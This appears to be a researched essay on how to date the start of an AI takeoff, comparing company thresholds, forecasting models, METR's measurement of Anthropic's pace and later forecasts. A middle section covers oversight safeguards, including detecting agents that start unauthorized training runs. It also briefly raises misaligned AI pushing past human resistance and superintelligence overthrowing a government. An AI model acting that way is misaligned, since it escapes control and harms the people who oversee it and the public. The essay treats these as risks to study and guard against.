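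Smaller differences in wording can also change whether a threshold is met. If AI could do the researchers' work at three times their cost, it would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably exceed Google DeepMind's. "Any team" might mean at least one team or every team, and a company could meet the first condition years before the second. The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024, Google DeepMind uses an unspecified past period, and Anthropic uses its fastest progress without AI.

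OpenAI's lagging sign would give the least time to react because it must persist for several months. If the company worked at five times its 2024 pace for three months, it would make 15 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the sign counted. The leading sign is meant to give earlier warning, but OpenAI specifies no test for "superhuman", so the company would have to judge for itself whether an agent qualified.

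### Who decides, and with what incentive

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on each risk assessment. The officer also interprets the policy's wording. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, receive the risk report and the decision. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the extra risk small.

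The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. It can also elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At least 200 employees see each final risk report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. These are real checks on a dishonest assessment, but they are weaker against an honest judgment that happens to suit the company, because the policy's wording allows several defensible answers.

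Anthropic had mixed incentives to disclose a crossing in November. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, which is a strong reason to disclose. Investors might also take the crossing as a sign of technical success. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* reports that a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety accused the company of using safety as an image strategy to attract investors and employees. The announcement drew this kind of criticism just before the share sale, which is a reason against disclosing.

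The company also gave up little by declaring the threshold crossed, because crossing it did not require a pause. If the policy had halted training at a factor of 2, Anthropic could have pointed to the same figure of 1.97, or to its researchers' doubts, and continued, which would also have been defensible. A company is therefore most likely to announce early that it has crossed a vague threshold when little depends on it, and late when a lot does.

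A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had published broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson said that a revision in October 2024 had made the original policy outdated. The board must now approve changes, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold has changed.

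Anthropic already suggests some remedies in its own document. Third parties would eventually decide which companies need to prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Earlier thresholds would be added that are easier to measure and that trigger less demanding safeguards. Publishing the baseline as a number and naming the index before the scores come in would take the company very little effort and remove much of the room for interpretation.

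### Red lines that nobody may cross

Company thresholds permit the activity they measure, with conditions, whereas a red line forbids it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

This line does not depend on a baseline or a rate of progress, so a company could not argue over whether 1.97 counts as 2. But "approval" is ambiguous. An engineer who reads every change before it goes into a model has approved it, but formally so has a manager who once gave an agent permission to merge its own code for a year. Such blanket approval becomes more tempting as AI does more research, and a company could avoid crossing the line while people lost track of what they were approving.

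*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, and proposes minimum safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Two of these are that developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and that they should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.

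An auditor could test both without determining whether progress has doubled. For the first, the auditor could pick a recent change to a model's training and ask the staff responsible to explain, without AI's help, what the change did and why they believed it was safe. For the second, the company could secretly have an agent start an unauthorized run and time how long it took anyone to notice. If the staff can't explain the change, or nobody notices the run, human control has weakened even if the pace of progress is still normal.

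## How the choice of threshold moves the start date

Changing only the starting threshold in a forecasting model can almost double the predicted length of the takeoff. Tom Davidson showed this in 2023 in work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### Davidson's two clocks

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* discusses Davidson's model, which assumes that AI improves as companies train it with more computing power and better algorithms. As AI improves, it automates more tasks, including the research that produces better chips and algorithms. Davidson's main measure of takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. He also gives probabilities for how long AI would take to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research.

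| Takeoff lasts less than | Chance, timed by the whole economy | Chance, timed by AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson's median takeoff lasts three years measured from the economic threshold and about five and a half years measured from the research threshold. We estimated the second number by interpolating between his figures on a logarithmic scale. His figures assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, and he warns that they are not robust.

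The clocks differ because Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40% of AI research and make that research 1.8 times as fast. The economic clock therefore leaves out the slow early part of the process. The dates below are invented to illustrate this.

| | AI research | Whole economy |
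|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of the tasks | January 2026 | January 2029 |
| AI can do all of them | January 2031 | July 2031 |
| Length of takeoff | 5 years | 2.5 years |

AI research is three years ahead of the economy at the 20% mark but only six months ahead at the end, because AI is improving much faster by then.

Switching from the economic clock to the research clock lowers the chance of a takeoff under three years from 50% to 30%. A very different assumption about the technology changes the chance by about as much. Davidson reports that it rises from 50% to 70% if training an AI that can do everything takes 100,000 times less computing power than his central estimate.

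Both clocks measure what AI could do. Davidson thinks that if the AI is aligned, its actual use would spread much more slowly, taking perhaps ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. If the AI is not aligned, he expects its impact to grow faster than its abilities, because it could force its way past those obstacles.

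An early 2025 update of the model used newer data, in which effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. The update also assumed that AI could already do a small share of AI research, which implied that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. These changes moved the date of full economic automation from about 2040 to about 2030. But "crunch time", the period between AI that can automate a small but significant part of the economy and AI that can automate all of it, shrank only from four years to two or three. People can therefore disagree by a decade about when a takeoff will happen and still roughly agree on how long it will last.

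### Start dates from April 2024 to November 2026

The table applies the main thresholds to the record up to early December 2026. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each threshold was crossed, not whether crossing it marked the start of a takeoff.

| Threshold | Date of crossing | When outsiders could know | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth on Epoch AI's index | April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | High |
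| AI writes most of Anthropic's new code | Between February 2025 and May 2026 | June 2026 | High, for one company |
| Anthropic's scores grow almost twice as fast | October 2025 | November 5, 2026 | Moderate |
| Claude Mythos Preview jumps ahead of Anthropic's trend | April 2026 | April 2026 | High for a jump, low for a lasting change |
| AI leads 20% of Anthropic's AI research | Between February and August 2026 | September 2026 | Low to moderate, because an AI judged the records |
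| Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI | By October 2026 | November 5, 2026 | Moderate for the pace, lower for the cause |
| Anthropic meets its own policy's threshold | Between July and November 2026 | November 2026 | Moderate, with the date in dispute |
| AI's contribution alone doubles the pace | Not shown | | The central estimate is 1.7 times |
| Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher | Not shown | | High that neither had arrived publicly |
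| Feedback sustains itself | Not shown | | Low, because estimates differ up to tenfold |
| World output doubles in four years | Not crossed | Up to four years after growth speeds up | High |

The crossings so far span more than two and a half years. The earliest has some of the best data because the scores behind it are public. But Epoch AI connects the acceleration it marks with reasoning models, which makes it a poor candidate for the start of a takeoff if AI must have caused the acceleration.

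The code threshold has the opposite problem. AI was certainly writing the code, but its share of the code doesn't measure how much faster research went. Anthropic also hasn't said when that share passed half. If it rose along a smooth S-shaped curve from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026, it passed 50% around the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* also reports the company's results on an internal test where each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI was improving quickly at useful engineering around the time it took over most of the coding, but neither the code share nor the speedup gives a natural start date.

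Two rows of the table come from METR's study of Anthropic. The start date is October 2025 if any doubling counts, but later if AI must be the main cause, because other causes probably played a large role at first.

How much later depends on how quickly AI's contribution grew. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasts assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If that factor grew by a constant percentage each month, it passed 1.5 around the start of September and would reach 2 around the beginning of February 2027. Both of the forecast's numbers are very uncertain, but the extrapolation shows that "twice as fast" and "twice as fast because of AI" could have start dates well over a year apart.

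### Todd's evidence for an acceleration in early 2026

In the spring of 2026, people who could see only released models had their best reason to suspect a takeoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power to ask whether AI had begun to drive an acceleration.

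Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. A reader pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's own scores, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale. The model could be well above Anthropic's trend and close to the industry's because Anthropic had previously been behind.

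Revenue had a similar problem, because growth in combined revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at roughly those rates.

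Todd then checked whether AI could have helped Anthropic's researchers enough to explain Mythos. To make six months of progress in two, they would have had to move three times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic itself calculated that even the staff's figure would less than double the pace of progress. The staff had also been using weaker models while they built Mythos.

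The price of computing power was more suggestive. It normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had risen by 30% in four months. If AI workers become more useful while chips remain scarce, people will pay more to rent the chips that run them. Todd noted that prices had a lot of room to rise, because a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run around ten GPT-5-level AI workers, while a typical American office worker earns about $50 an hour. He couldn't tell whether the increase was the start of a trend or a temporary result of popular new coding tools.

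Todd thought Mythos was most likely a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. It cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. *Over eight months of progress in two* also considers whether the training run was unusually large. Its guess is that training Mythos took about 10^27 arithmetic operations, close to the industry's long-run trend but perhaps above Anthropic's. If it was above Anthropic's trend, the pace of progress could fall back once the company's training runs returned to their usual rate of growth.

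Todd concluded that it was "too early to tell" and listed things to watch over the next three months, including whether the next big models were above trend and whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast. Mowshowitz concedes that released models alone still hadn't settled the question by November. Revenue even seemed to be evidence against a lasting change. His *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* lists a segment on why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Unreleased models, which Todd couldn't see, made a lasting change look more likely.

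### Thirteen months to learn of a change

If Anthropic's pace changed in October 2025, the public learned of it thirteen months later. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's result on November 5, 2026, the day METR published it. METR's 11 weeks of work inside the company account for only a small part of the delay. For most of the year, there were too few new models to distinguish a faster trend from luck, and outsiders could not see the scores of the strongest ones.

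The delay misled people who follow AI progress for a living. On August 16, ten months after the apparent change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They had just improved their model by adding estimates of coding uplift and companies' revenue. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. After reading METR's report, they concluded that AI probably was making progress that fast.

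Their mistake came from a lack of data as well as from the model. A government relying on the same public evidence in August would have had little reason to think it needed to act within months.

Outsiders learned of AI's share of the code much sooner, about a month after it reached 80%, but only because Anthropic chose to publish it. They waited longest to learn of the change in the pace of progress, which is closest to the definition of a takeoff. This delay could shrink, since a larger acceleration takes less time to detect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. An evaluator with this access can examine each new model as it arrives. But companies still decide who gets access, and an evaluator who sees an acceleration may not be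 free to publish the evidence.

### Forecasts for the thresholds still ahead

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They roughly define this threshold as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is closer to Cotra's parity than to her full automation.

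They get their dates in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgment about experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff surveys | Reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
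| A simple model by Davidson | Better software alone is enough to cause an explosion | During 2027 |
| The group's full model | Only simulations where AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The full model's date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The forecast depends on how quickly AI reached a speed-up of 1.7 times, as well as on that level itself, so the 1.7 figure alone can make the milestone seem too close.

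The predicted dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error there would move several dates together. The same forecasters have also revised their own dates by more than the table's full range. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. His median for the more demanding Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. In November 2026 he and his colleagues gave that milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

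Kokotajlo's median forecast for the earlier Automated Coder milestone also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This change appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), well before METR's report on Anthropic.

Other forecasters who take METR's findings seriously are less confident about 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano's forecast is for a much more dangerous milestone. Dwarkesh Patel summarizes him as seeing a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

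If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in September 2027, the period leading up to it will be almost three and a half years long counted from the April 2024 acceleration, just under two years counted from October 2025, and eleven months counted from October 2026.

### The case for later dates

Forecasts for 2027 extrapolate from a short period of unusually fast progress, mostly at one company. Progress could slow. Careful forecasters also sometimes move their dates later, as Lifland did in July 2025 after correcting his group's model and accounting for "downlift", the finding that AI could slow programmers down. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks also changed several times during its study.

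Mother Jones reports that even people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly agree that the most extreme risks are still a few years away. *Broad Timelines* argues, according to one reply's summary, that forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and that people should plan accordingly. Someone can put a substantial probability on 2027 and still think a later date is more likely. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one that fails if the crucial events come later.

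In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to expect a slower transformation. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

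Their argument affects each threshold differently. If they are right about organizations, the economic thresholds could be many years away even if Anthropic's pace doubles again. If they are right about open-ended tasks, a Superhuman AI Researcher could also take longer than the forecasts imply, because it has to choose research directions as well as pursue them. But neither claim contradicts the acceleration that METR measured on well-specified tasks.

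### Disagreements about words and about facts

When people disagree about when a takeoff starts, asking them to date the same threshold can show why. If their dates then match, they disagreed only about the definition of the start; otherwise, they disagree about what has happened or what will happen next.

Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo both accept METR's broad finding about Anthropic's pace. In November, Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold in its policy, a doubled pace. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a much faster process in which AI takes over research, would happen in 2027. Either could adopt the other's date without changing their view of Anthropic's data, because the two dates refer to different events. Cotra also defines full automation of AI research as a separate, more demanding milestone, so she could consistently give two different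 dates herself.

Naam and Lifland, by contrast, disagree about the facts. Lifland and his colleagues treat METR's estimate as evidence that AI is greatly accelerating AI research. Naam doesn't trust benchmarks to show that. Even if they agreed to date the start of the takeoff to when AI doubles the pace of progress on real research tasks, Lifland could still argue that this was close, and Naam could reply that the data didn't show that.

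Naam and METR may disagree partly because they looked at different companies, and both could be right about the companies they studied. Naam relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures on real tasks, while METR studied Anthropic. If Anthropic published its agents' success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has done, both could argue from the same figures.

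A dispute can also be partly about definitions and partly about facts. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, Greenblatt first asked what this meant. He proposed that AI should count as a fourfold gain only if the company would be just as well off without it but with every employee working four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. By this standard, he thought a fourfold gain very unlikely. But he also wrote, in the title of his post on the Redwood Research blog, that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it. Once he had fixed the definition, the remaining disagreement was about a fact that a good trial could settle.

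Lifland and Mowshowitz use the same milestone and accept much the same evidence, but one thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is likely and the other puts the chance slightly below 50%. Their estimates could be as close as 55% and 45%. No definition would remove this difference, and the outcome would be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better.
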